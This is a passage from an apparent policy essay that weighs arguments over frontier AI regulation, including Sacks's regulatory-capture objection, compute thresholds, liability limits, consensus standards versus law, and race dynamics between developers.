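David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. He argued that fixed compliance costs burden small developers more than large ones. If risk assessments and audits cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while a startup with $40 million would spend half. Sacks added that a large laboratory has a single model family to assess, while businesses are adopting many small custom models, for which such rules would not work at all.

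Much of this dispute is about which models the rules should cover. In October Sacks criticized a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that would have applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Leading models use about 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. But Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Legislators could address that objection with a higher threshold or a revenue test like California's. A small company with a dangerous model might then escape the rules, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download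 and alter.

A limit on the pace of the whole industry is harder to defend against the charge of capture, because it could preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it began. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei first proposed a slowdown in September. This is a good reason for someone without a stake in the result to design the limit, though it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong. The power to block training, by contrast, would fall most heavily on the leading developers, so it would be a strange choice for a company that only wanted to burden its rivals.

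Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He considers safety the developers' responsibility and thinks concern about AI is "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Liability has the advantage that no official needs to know in advance which precautions are best.

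Liability works less well when the damage could exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion in damage, which is an expected loss of $20 billion a year. A developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion a year. Liability alone gives it no reason to spend more than $5 billion a year on prevention, although society would benefit from spending up to $20 billion. Governments can also combine liability with regulation. The EU has binding rules for frontier models and will apply strict product liability rules from 9 December.

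### Law for the duty, standards for the detail

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, is an influential argument for combining standards with regulation. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They proposed that experts define safety requirements through a standard-setting process, that developers register with and report to a regulator, and that the regulator be able to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. They considered self-regulation an important first step but thought that government would have to ensure compliance.

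*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes regulating frontier AI in stages. Legislators would begin with broad duties, such as keeping AI systems safe and secure. A regulator would closely supervise how developers met these duties and urgently build its own expertise. More specific rules would probably follow as people learned which practices worked. The proposal is based on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Mueller and Yoo share most of these assumptions but draw a different conclusion.

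ANSI told the White House that when the government decides regulation is necessary, it can very often incorporate a consensus standard into the law at no cost to taxpayers.

Regulation could limit the risk while a standard specifies how to test for it. For example, Congress could forbid developers to release a model that substantially raises the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack, and an agency could decide how large an increase is too much. An INCITS standard would describe how to run the tests, which experts should take part and what records to keep. A developer that followed the standard would be presumed to have tested its model properly, but the agency could overturn that presumption with evidence that the tests missed something. If the committee finished the standard late, the duty would still apply, and each developer would have to defend its own method.

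That last provision matters because EU lawmakers postponed some of the AI Act's duties when the standards for them were late. The combined model could also fail less visibly, because an agency without its own experts would tend to accept whatever the committee wrote. The law would then attach penalties to a privately written rule but add very little independent judgement.

### Can officials know enough?

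Mueller and Yoo doubt that any agency could match the expertise spread across the private sector. Companies learn about failures by building and running models, and they can outbid the government for staff. Salaries for new AI PhDs have reached $800,000. At that rate, the federal testing centre's entire $10 million annual budget would pay for 12 of them. Mueller and Yoo also argue that expertise in one use of AI, such as medicine, may be of little help in another, so a handful of generalists would not be enough.

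This objection is strong against an agency that tries to regulate every use of AI, but weaker against one that supervises a dozen or so frontier developers for a short list of severe risks. Such an agency needs to be able to judge whether the developers' evidence is convincing, not to build better models than their engineers can, and a law could give it the access to do so. Governments also have their own expertise in biological weapons and cyberattacks, some of it classified. Congress and the administration could raise the testing centre's budget.

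Government testers and a developer's own staff could help settle the matter by examining the same unreleased models without seeing each other's results. If the government testers regularly found serious dangers that the company had missed, the case for public oversight would be much stronger. If they took longer and found only what the company already knew, Mueller and Yoo would have the stronger argument.

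### Does competition undermine voluntary restraint?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". An invented example shows how this could happen even if every company wanted to be careful. Two developers must each decide whether to delay a model for three months of safety work. The table shows what each would gain or lose, in billions of dollars, including its share of the cost of any accidents.

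| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A −1, B −1 | A −4, B +2 |
| A releases | A +2, B −4 | A −3, B −3 |

Company A does better by releasing, whatever Company B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release, and each loses $3 billion. A law that made both wait would save each of them $2 billion. This is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation requiring something it would not do voluntarily.

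Amodei adds in a later essay that a single company's defection could endanger the public. If 12 developers each have a 95% chance of keeping a voluntary commitment, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all 12 keep it is 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 54%.

The best reply comes partly from Amodei himself, who also believes in a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mueller and Yoo would add that fear of regulation changes companies' incentives, since a company that releases carelessly may bring strict rules on everyone. Developers do sometimes make sacrifices voluntarily, as when Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment.

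But Anthropic voluntarily waits only 14 days before allowing a new model to help with research on its successors, far short of the 60 to 90 days suggested for the law. The difference may roughly reflect how much restraint the company thinks it can exercise alone. Four leading developers have also weakened earlier pledges to pause. Evidence for relying on voluntary standards would be a burdensome safeguard that, without any law requiring it, spread from one developer to its closest rivals and survived for a year or two after one of them dropped it.

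### Who may decide what risk is acceptable?

ANSI included acceptable risks among the subjects for private-sector-led standards. Mueller and Yoo recognize a problem with this, because a technical test can contain a value judgement. A benchmark for bias, for example, implies that some level of discrimination is tolerable. They argue that a committee can make such judgements legitimately if the people affected have a meaningful part in the decision.

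That condition is hard to meet, as one of their examples shows. If civil society groups make up 15% of the participants, a committee can in theory declare consensus even though most of those groups object. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring agreement within each group of stakeholders. ANSI's rules do not require this, and it would not help groups that were absent. Unions and consumer organizations, for example, seem to have been absent from the INCITS AI committee.

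Suppose a standards committee has to decide whether to tolerate a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people. Biologists can estimate how often the tests would miss a dangerous model, and engineers can estimate what the safeguards would cost, but neither can determine from their expertise how many deaths the public should risk in return for better or cheaper AI. If legislators make that choice badly, voters can at least remove them.

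Defenders of standards can point out that governments often make these decisions less openly than a standards committee does, as the White House did with its unpublished testing framework. Legislators can also avoid deciding, as California's did by leaving the decision to each developer.

ANSI's position will look much better if the INCITS draft sets a limit on risk, gives reasons for it, and wins acceptance from participants outside industry who had argued for a stricter limit. If the draft lets each developer set its own limit, the committee will have left the decision with the companies, and the argument that an open process makes the decision legitimate will no longer apply.

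### Would early rules fix bad practice in place?

Mueller and Yoo's best historical example of premature rules is the contest over internet standards in the late 1980s and early 1990s. ISO designed a complete set of networking standards, known as OSI, before engineers had built and tested much of it. Many governments supported OSI, but it was too complicated. The protocols that won came from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which approved protocols only after people had shown that they worked.

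The OSI example is only partly a warning about government, since ISO is a private standards body and committees can also standardize too early. The damage was limited because engineers could ignore OSI, which is a reason to be careful about making an untested specification compulsory, whoever wrote it.

Numerical thresholds can go out of date too. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computing power, and some commentators said the threshold would already have been obsolete. Sacks, by contrast, objects that a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> covers too many models. A single threshold can miss an efficient but dangerous model while also covering a large but harmless one.

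Supporters of regulation can reply that a law need not prescribe a method. For example, it could require developers to test for biological risk and show the results to a regulator, without specifying which test to use. Delay is also more dangerous for AI than it was for computer networks, because engineers could replace a poor protocol, but nobody can reverse a pandemic. Amodei has described political institutions as slow-moving (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). If legislators take years to act, waiting for the science to mature could leave the public without rules when they are most needed. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge the argument for acting early, but answer that an unproven standard may give only an illusion of safety.

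Both sides could learn from how developers and regulators respond when researchers publish a clearly better test for a dangerous capability. If developers under a binding rule kept using the old test because regulators already accepted it, while developers not bound by the rule switched, the fear that regulation locks in bad practice would be justified. If the regulator pressed companies to adopt the better test within a few months, general duties would look more adaptable than Mueller and Yoo expect. The European AI Office will probably provide the first real cases.
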